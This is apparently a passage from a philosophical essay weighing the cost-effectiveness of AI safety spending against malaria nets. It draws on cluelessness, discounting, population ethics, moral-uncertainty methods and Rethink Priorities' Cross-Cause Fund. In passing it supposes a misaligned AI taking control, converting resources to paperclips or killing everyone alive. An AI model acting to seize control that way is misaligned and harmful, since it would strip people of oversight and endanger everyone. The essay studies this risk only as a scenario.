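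This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which tells us to assign equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle gives contradictory answers. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, you could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or much less (red, blue, green and other colours). Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since medical statistics depends on one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. Her verdict on the old lady still seems sound, because nobody can name a reason why helping people across roads would favour dictators.

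With malaria nets, people can name such reasons on both sides. Saving children may enlarge the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Nets from foreign donors may weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

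With a hundred trillion future lives at stake, even small side effects can matter. A billion dollars' worth of bed nets saves about 200,000 people. If the nets also raised the risk of extinction by 1 in 500 million, the expected loss would equal the number of lives saved.

### When neither option is better

Some philosophers think that people with evidence like this should have imprecise credences, meaning a range of probabilities in place of one number. Suppose the billion-dollar programme will either lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 or raise it by the same amount, so that 10 billion expected lives are at stake either way. If the chance that it helps is somewhere between 40% and 70%, its expected effect lies between these two results:

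0.4 × 10 billion − 0.6 × 10 billion = −2 billion lives

0.7 × 10 billion − 0.3 × 10 billion = +4 billion lives

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) considers a rule for such cases called maximality, which ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. By this rule the programme is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, but the two are not equally good either. If they were, adding a bonus that saves a thousand people would make the programme better than doing nothing. With the bonus, however, its expected value still ranges from almost −2 billion to just over 4 billion, so the rule still does not rank it above doing nothing.

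Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The direct effects strongly favour the malaria charity, but he argues that long-term effects account for almost all the difference in expected value. He thinks our evidence about those long-term effects is so ambiguous that at least one reasonable set of probabilities favours Make-A-Wish. If so, someone who wants only to do the most good may give to either. He expects similar results for other leading health charities, and doubts that work on AI or other extinction risks is an exception, because we have no good evidence that it succeeds.

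Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the range must be so wide, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities anyway. The maximality rule also has an awkward result, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet wins $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it does not, while another bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Yet if the event's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, the rule lets you refuse each bet in turn and miss the $5.

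A stricter rule permits an option only if it is the best available on at least one probability in the range. This could exclude Make-A-Wish once we consider more causes. A campaign to slow AI down should do more good than granting wishes if AI safety research does harm by speeding up AI, and the research should do more good than granting wishes if it helps. Make-A-Wish might then never come first, although we could not say which of the other two does. Mogensen makes a similar point about nets and family planning, but warns that the alternative may have bad side effects of its own, and a campaign to slow AI may have them too.

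### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives a reason to expect wide ranges. Unawareness means that many possible outcomes have never occurred to us and that we picture the others only roughly, whereas a gambler can at least list the possible results of a bet. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both futures in which an AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and futures in which it leaves humans 1% of space.

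The outcomes nobody has thought of cancel out for the old lady, but DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume they do here, because each effect we discover is evidence about the ones we haven't. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds, and then learn that public sympathy for AI could help a hostile system take control. You now have some reason to suspect that other undiscovered effects are bad too. The strength of that reason depends on how people come to notice such effects, and an activist may mostly notice the ones that favour action.

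DiGiovanni uses the example of AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. The model has four long-term outcomes: permanent rule by AI, by benevolent humans, or by malevolent humans, and everything else. The table shows three changes in assumptions that each reverse the result. Values are in arbitrary units.

| Disputed point | Favourable assumption | Net effect | Unfavourable assumption | Net effect |
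|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of benevolent human rule, if AI rule is worth 0.7 | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Effect of the work on the chance of AI rule | Falls by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | Rises by 0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| What replaces AI rule when the work prevents it | Always benevolent human rule | +0.0010 | Benevolent human rule a fifth of the time, otherwise something worse than AI rule | −0.0003 |

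In the top row, the work lowers the chance of AI rule by two percentage points but raises the chance of rule by benevolent humans by only one. For the work to do any good, rule by benevolent humans therefore has to be about twice as good as rule by AI.

DiGiovanni says openly that the numbers are made up, but thinks that narrower ranges would be even more arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill disagree, and do not think that any reasonable set of probabilities puts the benefit of AI risk work as low as 0.001 lives per $100, or $100,000 per life. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how easily such work can backfire. The table shows that the sign can change, but not that every entry is reasonable. Its top row depends on how good an AI-run future would be, which is very hard to find out. The other two rows depend partly on what companies and governments will do in the next few years, and evidence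 can narrow those estimates.

### Where the sign is in dispute

Safety research can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly, began partly as alignment research. It also helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which drew a lot of money into AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended it in 2023 against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. DiGiovanni similarly worries that work on AI control might speed up AI progress, make companies complacent about misalignment, or attract people who would otherwise have done something more useful.

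A pause can backfire by letting a less careful company take the lead. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, a careless rival has a 20% chance, and the rival is 20% likely to win the race. The total risk is 12% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%). If the careful company pauses and cuts its own risk to 9%, the total falls only if the rival's chance of winning stays below about 27%. If we know only that this chance would end up between 20% and 40%, we can't tell whether the pause helps. The problem is smaller for an agreement that binds both companies, although countries outside the agreement could still catch up.

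Many longtermists have hoped that work on existential risk would escape cluelessness, because we can identify the dangers and act against them now. Thorstad doubts this, arguing that if earlier estimates of the work's value overlooked at least three important factors, they have probably overlooked others. His three factors, which include background risk and falling birth rates, mostly make the work less valuable without making it harmful. Faster AI progress and a change of leader are more serious for AI safety work because they can make it do more harm than good.

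### Acting on a best guess

Many critics of the cluelessness argument would estimate the probabilities as well as they can and act on the result. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, holds that people make better decisions with precise estimates than with imprecise ones. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and he thinks similar reasoning should give us better-than-chance guesses about which actions do good. A small advantage over chance would be enough, because if the programme is 51% likely to help, it gains 200 million lives in expectation.

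DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, replies that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences track the truth. Forecasting tournaments test predictions about familiar institutions over a few years, not about superintelligence or the settlement of space. *Should you go with your best guess?* similarly argues that the right answer may be indeterminate, so we should sometimes suspend judgment.

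Even people who accept imprecise credences have a reason to keep them fairly narrow. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that someone who responds to a lack of evidence by spreading their credence over the whole range from 0 to 1 cannot, in some cases, learn from experience. Whatever evidence arrives, some probabilities in the range start so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly move.

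Greaves also points out that everyday decisions have the same structure. There are good arguments on both sides about which job to take or whether to have children, and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people use their judgment without much worry. DiGiovanni answers that we understand those decisions far better, and that we should suspend judgment only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where this line falls. There is probably no sharp line, but the effects of safety work over the next five years are much more like those of everyday decisions than its effects over a million years are, so best guesses deserve more trust when they concern people now alive.

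### Keeping options open

Another reply favours actions that should be useful however the future turns out, such as saving money, doing research or promoting peace. Brian Tomasik thinks that promoting peace and philosophical reflection would have been among the best things an altruist in 1800 could have done for us. DiGiovanni objects that success over two centuries on Earth is weak evidence about effects on the whole future, and that attempts to leave the choice to better-informed successors can also backfire. For example, if one donor saves, others might be persuaded to save too, leaving an urgent project without money.

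Saving for later is also risky if advanced AI arrives soon. Reversibility is a better guide, because developers who postpone releasing a model can still release it later, but nobody can recall its weights once people have downloaded them. Even someone who is unsure what to do next therefore has reason to be cautious about releases, provided that waiting does not let a careless rival take the lead.

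### Ignoring what we cannot weigh

A person could also set aside the effects they are clueless about and act on the rest. The Global Priorities Institute notes that some philosophers reach a similar position because they think only direct effects should morally count when we choose whom to aid. According to DiGiovanni, setting effects aside arguably favours causes that help people soon, but the way we group the effects seems arbitrary. For example, someone could single out one scenario in which bed nets raise the risk of extinction, claim to be clueless about the rest, and oppose bed nets. Grouping effects by whether they reach people now alive is much less arbitrary, since many people already think they owe more to the living.

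This makes the case for AI safety simpler. Nobody has to compare a human civilization in space with an AI one, because nearly everyone now alive would be worse off if AI killed them. The remaining question is whether the work lowers that risk. Suppose again that the programme either lowers or raises extinction risk by 1 in 10,000. The table shows how likely the programme must be to help for it to break even.

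| Who is deciding | What the programme has to beat | Break-even chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A longtermist donor | The 200,000 lives that nets would save | 50.001% |
| The US government, for its own citizens | The $1 billion cost, at $7 million per life | 50.2% |
| A donor who counts only people now alive | The 200,000 lives that nets would save | 62.5% |

If the chance lies between 40% and 70%, none of the three can say that the programme is better. If the chance lies between 55% and 70%, the government should pay for the programme, but the donor who counts only people now alive still cannot rank it against nets. The longtermist should choose the programme, because even at 55% it gains a billion expected lives. To match that, the side effects of nets would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 100,000. Mogensen's doubts about nets matter much less if we can be fairly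 confident that the AI work helps.

A donor who ignores any effect that they can't classify as good or bad has to judge each kind of AI work separately. Protecting model weights from thieves and testing for dangerous abilities do little to make AI more capable, so they are more likely to count as good than research that also makes AI products more useful. If even their effect on the risk is unclear, the donor has to leave it out, which makes global health the better choice. A donor who also counts farmed animals may be unsure about malaria nets too, because many of the people they save will eat meat. Campaigns for better conditions on farms would then have the clearest foreseeable benefit.

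## How the premises combine

People who doubt one premise of the case for AI safety often doubt others too. Someone might think AI minds could have good lives, discount the far future a little, and suspect that safety work achieves less than its supporters hope. A single formula shows why the effects of such doubts do not simply multiply.

Suppose the billion-dollar programme lowers the chance of an AI takeover that would kill everyone now alive. Its expected benefit, measured in good lives, is

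benefit = cut in risk × [8 billion + N × (1 − s)]

The 8 billion are the people alive today. N is the number of future lives, after any discount for time or later dangers, and s is the value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human-run one. With the original inputs (a cut of 1 in 10,000, N = 10^14 and s = 0), the benefit is 10 billion lives.

A discount rate or a high risk of extinction in later centuries shrinks N. A good AI-run future shrinks the factor 1 − s. A narrow person-affecting view removes the second term entirely. That term becomes negative if s is greater than 1, or if humans would have had a bad future and nothing would replace them. Risk aversion and cluelessness don't change the formula, but they are reasons not to choose by its average result.

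### Several changes at once

The table gives the cost per life's worth of welfare when one, two or three inputs change.

| Inputs changed | Long-term stake, N × (1 − s) | Cost | Compared with nets at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 trillion | $0.10 | 50,000 times better |
| s = 0.9 | 10 trillion | $1 | 5,000 times better |
| 1% discount rate | 10 billion | $560 | 9 times better |
| 1% discount rate, s = 0.9 | 1 billion | $1,110 | 4.5 times better |
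| 1% discount rate, s = 1.1 | −1 billion | $1,430 | 3.5 times better |
| 1% discount rate, 20% extinction risk per century | 8.2 billion | $620 | 8 times better |
| 20% risk per century, s = 0.9 | 5 billion | $770 | 6.5 times better |
| 20% risk per century, s = 0.9, cut of only 1 in 100,000 | 5 billion | $7,700 | 1.5 times worse |

Setting s at 0.9 makes the same benefit ten times as expensive if there is no discount, but only twice as expensive at a discount rate of 1%. This is because the discount already reduces the long-term stake to nearly the same size as the 8 billion people now alive, whose interests do not depend on s. Setting s at 0.9 then reduces the long-term stake to 1 billion, so most of the benefit goes to people now alive.

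Discounting can also make the programme beneficial when it would otherwise be harmful. If an AI-run future would be 10% better than a human one and later lives count in full, preventing the takeover does enormous harm on the total view. At a 1% discount rate it does good, because the lives it saves now outweigh the discounted loss. This discount raises the value of s at which the programme becomes harmful from 1.00008 to 1.8. Discounting has the same effect if lives in a human future would be bad on average. Without a discount, preventing extinction is harmful if the average future life is even 1/12,500 as bad as a good life is good, but with a 1% discount it has to be 80% as bad.

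The last row uses no moral discount. It combines a lasting 20% risk per century, a fairly good AI-run future, and Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of what $1 billion achieves. Any two of these assumptions leave the programme at least 2.9 times as good as malaria nets, but all three together make it worse than the nets. A total utilitarian could therefore reject the best-donation claim for largely empirical reasons.

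The wide person-affecting view gives a similar result. On the cautious estimate, steering away from a bad but populated future costs $20 per life's worth of welfare if a tenth of AI catastrophes would lead to such a future. A 1% discount rate raises the cost to $200,000. This work is more cost-effective than bed nets only if the discount rate is below about 0.025% a year. Greaves and MacAskill's reply to person-affecting views therefore also depends on their rejection of pure time preference.

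### Premises that matter only if others hold

The time of perils hypothesis matters enormously to someone with no time preference but hardly at all to someone who discounts at 1% a year. At that discount rate, moving from a permanent 20% risk per century to no later risk raises N only from 8.2 billion to 10 billion, because the discount already gives later centuries little weight.

Cluelessness, by contrast, matters more when the stakes are smaller. Suppose the programme is between 55% and 70% likely to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. On the total view, saving a life then costs between 25 cents and $1, so the programme is more cost-effective than nets across the whole range. At a 1% discount rate the cost is between $1,400 and $5,600, and on a narrow view it is between about $3,100 and $12,500. Both of these ranges include the cost of saving a life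 with nets, so a donor who will not settle on one probability cannot rank the programme against nets.

Two fairly modest doubts can also combine to remove the case for delay. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. On the total view, the best delay is then 53 years. Setting s to 0.9 alone shortens it to 30 years, and a background risk of 20% per century alone shortens it to 22. With both changes, it is best to launch immediately, because launching is best once the risk from AI is below 21.8%, and it starts at 20%.

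*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a critical review of the 2023 Rethink Priorities reports that include Bernard's and Muñoz Morán's, considers what work could still be valuable if there is no time of perils. It points out that surviving one danger does not protect humanity from the next, whereas a lock-in might last by itself. Helping to choose a better lock-in could therefore have lasting effects.

It also mentions the main difficulty, which is that a good lock-in stops the benefit from fading, but later extinction would still end it. The steering programme lowers the chance of a half-as-good future by 1 in 10,000. At a 20% extinction risk per century, it costs $400 per life's worth of welfare, compared with 20 cents in the original example.

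Rethink Priorities also built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model for the sequence. Users enter a range of values for each input, and the model returns a range of results. According to the review, the results for existential risk depended heavily on future population, and rare combinations of extreme inputs could decide the average. Correlations between inputs also mattered. If safety work tends to succeed in the same worlds that have long futures, multiplying the two averages understates the work's value.

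Another report in the sequence counted only the next few generations. It found existential risk work competitive with animal welfare and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. The ninefold advantage at a 1% discount rate is close to that limit.

### Worldviews and the five claims

The next table applies these results to eight worldviews. When a cell begins with "if", the claim depends on the fact that follows. For the best-donation claim, the only comparison is with malaria nets. The delay thresholds assume that safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year.

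| Worldview | Public spending | Best donation | Overriding priority | Delay | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, AI-run future worth little | Supported | Supported | If later risk becomes very low | If a pause lowers the risk and can end | Prevent takeover, or improve what survives if surviving futures vary widely |
| Total view, AI-run future about as good (s near 1) | If s is no higher than 1 | If s is below 1 | If s is clearly below 1 | If s is below about 0.995 | Improve what survives, including AI values |
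| Total view, 1% discount rate | Supported | If $1 billion cuts the risk by over 1 in 90,000 | Opposed | If the risk at launch would be above 9% | Prevent extinction |
| Narrow person-affecting | Supported | If $1 billion cuts the risk by over 1 in 40,000 | Opposed | If the risk at launch would be above 7% | Prevent extinction |
| Wide person-affecting | Supported | If a takeover would leave many people living badly, or the cut is over 1 in 40,000 | If a takeover would leave many people living badly | If a takeover would leave many people living badly, or the risk is above 7% | Improve what survives |
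| Priority to suffering | If the work makes extreme suffering less likely | If it does so more cheaply than other causes | Opposed for preventing extinction | If slower development makes the worst outcomes less likely | Prevent extreme suffering |
| Ignores remote chances | Supported | If donors judge gifts as part of a joint effort | Opposed | If a pause changes the risk noticeably | Prevent extinction |
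| Sets aside effects too uncertain to judge | If the work is over 50.2% likely to help | If it is over 62.5% likely to help | Opposed | If rivals would slow down too | Prevent extinction, through security and testing |

Better evidence about what safety spending achieves would settle the best-donation claim for someone with a 1% discount rate or a narrow view, but it would not persuade them of the overriding-priority claim, which requires the future to be vast and to count nearly in full.

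### Choosing without settling the philosophy

Few people are certain that any one row is correct. One way to act under moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. For each option, you multiply the value each theory gives it by your credence in that theory (how likely you think it is to be true) and add the results. You then choose the option with the highest total.

Under this method, the theory with the largest numbers tends to determine the result, as Greaves and Ord found for theories of population ethics. If you are 99% confident in a narrow view and give the total view 1%, the programme's 10 billion future lives count as 100 million, at $10 each. Even on the cautious estimate of the programme's effect, a credence of about 1 in 8,300 in the total view is enough to make the programme better than nets. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* accepts this reasoning, and says that existential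 risk work only has to be hugely valuable on the theory its author finds most likely to "swamp" his other altruistic projects.

Large numbers of future lives can also count against the programme. If 1% of future lives are miserable and suffering has 1,000 times the weight of happiness, preventing extinction does harm equal to losing 90 billion good lives. A donor with 9% credence in the total view would have to oppose the programme if they also had just over 1% credence in this suffering-focused view.

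That result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. On the suffering-focused view, a happy life could count as 1 and a miserable one as −1,000, or they could count as 0.001 and −1. Both scales rank every option the same way, but on the second the loss is only 90 million lives and the total view wins easily. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires a reason to prefer one scale, and a theory's own rankings do not provide one. This is a stronger objection than the complaint that one theory dominates, since a theory with more at stake should arguably have more influence.

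A moral parliament avoids comparing units. Rethink Priorities offers a Moral Parliament tool in which each view is a party whose size reflects the user's confidence in it. The parties can then bargain. In Nash bargaining, they choose the budget that maximizes the product of their gains, with larger parties counting for more. Suppose a party with 20% of the seats wants to spend only on AI safety and the other 80% want only nets. If x is the share for AI safety, they maximize

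x^0.2 × (1 − x)^0.8

The product is highest at x = 20%. Multiplying the first party's gains by a hundred trillion does not change the answer.

Splitting the budget is simpler, because each view's supporters spend their own share. In this example it gives the same result as bargaining, but it can miss a good compromise. Suppose two equal parties each get 100 units of value from their own favourite project, nothing from the other's, and 80 from a third project. An even split gives each party 50, while under bargaining they fund the third project and each get 80. AI safety can be such a compromise. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, people with a narrow view and people with the total view both prefer it to nets, so they don't need to split the budget.

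The method used to combine moral theories can matter more than the theories themselves. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* compares results from the Moral Parliament tool when the beliefs stay the same and only the method changes. Depending on the method, global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risk could each receive at least 75% of the money. Adding one project to a list of nine also substantially changed the result under the Borda method, in which each theory awards points to projects by rank. The essay concludes that nobody should be very confident that one cause is best. That conclusion is fair when applied to the claim that AI safety is the best use of a donation, but much less so when applied to public spending on AI safety, which most of the worldviews support on their own.

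### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities applied these ideas to real donations by launching the Cross-Cause Fund. The fund divides donors' money among eight funds that work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities says the first distribution came to more than $700,000.

The model behind it estimates each fund's effects in a grid of six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and eight attitudes to risk. It then scores every fund under 14 worldviews. Each worldview has its own weights for animals and for each time period, its own attitude to risk, and a credence. For one kind of benefit,

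score = moral weight × sum over the periods of (benefit in the period × weight on the period)

The launch version combined the scores using nine methods, including expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, and averaged the resulting budgets. It allocated an assumed $200 million, $2 million at a time, and lowered each fund's score as it received more money. About 46% went to animal welfare, and the rest to global health and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share for animals to their numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks.

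The scores are extremely sensitive to the weight on the last period, which covers effects after 500 years. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives examples from the Donor Compass, a tool that lets donors run the model on their own beliefs. In one example, a risk-neutral donor who cares only about humans and gives the last period a tenth of full weight scores the biosecurity fund at about 10^31 and GiveWell's fund at about 20,000. On these figures, the two would tie if the weight on that period were about 2 in 10^28. The benefits in that period are around 10^32 years of life, while the running example's hundred trillion lives amount to about 7 × 10^15 years, so the model assumes a far larger future than the cautious estimate does.

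Rethink Priorities confirmed that any weight meaningfully above zero has this effect on a worldview's scores. The final split is more stable because five worldviews, with 30% of the credence between them, assign no value to anything more than 100 years away. Giving each worldview its own share of the budget therefore limits how much can go to the far future.

AI safety does surprisingly badly in these examples. For the risk-neutral donor, the AI fund scores about a tenth as much as the biosecurity and nuclear funds and gets nothing, even from a budget of $100 million. So someone can accept the longtermist premises and still reject the claim that AI safety is the best place to donate, if other work reduces extinction risk more cheaply. Rethink Priorities is less confident in this part of the allocation, because it depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each of AI, pathogens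 and nuclear weapons.

Attitudes to risk change the result even more. One sceptical profile gives less and less weight to the best 2.5% of outcomes and none to the best 0.1%.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The reversal results partly from the rule itself, which cuts the best outcomes but keeps the worst. A project with a small chance of greatly lowering extinction risk and a smaller chance of raising it can look harmful for this reason alone. A donor who distrusts extreme estimates should distrust the very bad ones as well as the very good ones.

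In the walkthrough, the result also depends heavily on the method of combining views. A donor with $10 million is 80% confident in the sceptical profile and 20% confident in the neutral one. If the donor divides the money between the two views in proportion to these credences, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor instead maximizes expected choiceworthiness, biosecurity gets everything. But the sceptical profile's scores are also enormous, so GiveWell would score higher than biosecurity if the donor's credence in the neutral profile fell below about 4.4%. The AI fund's score is positive only if that credence is above about 96%.

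Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned several inputs. Rethink Priorities had reduced the value of all work outside AI safety by 40% to account for the chance that AI would make that work irrelevant. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities said this figure came from informal conversations and his own judgement. Raising it to 90% would give AI safety only a little more money, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. Davis attributed the small increase for AI safety to diminishing returns, attitudes to risk and the way the worldviews are combined.

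Another critic, Vasco Grilo, objected that the lowest non-zero option for animals in the Donor Compass still gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's capacity for welfare, while comparing neuron counts would give about a millionth. He also asked why the model includes effects 500 years away but leaves out effects on soil animals, which are uncertain too. Rethink Priorities answered that researchers have established ways to model extinction risk and mostly agree that reducing it is good, but that they have no such methods or agreement for soil animals. This is a reasonable basis for a first version, though people who expect a bad future would not agree that reducing extinction risk is good. Rethink Priorities also conceded that assuming a time of perils is a weakness, since the risk might stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly.

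Nick Laing worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, which is why his own publishes its assumptions. He added that specific errors would be better evidence of bias than staff backgrounds. Publishing the inputs has already helped to catch small errors. When Grilo asked about the estimate for campaigns to free hens from cages, Rethink Priorities found that it had misreported the upper end of the range as 22 hens per dollar instead of 29.

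Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version that uses six methods of combining worldviews. This version separates the chance that effects fade from cluelessness about whether they are good. It also lets users assume that AI will increase a fund's effectiveness, not only that AI will reduce it. Rethink Priorities says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it is preparing a detailed analysis of how much each input changes the allocation.
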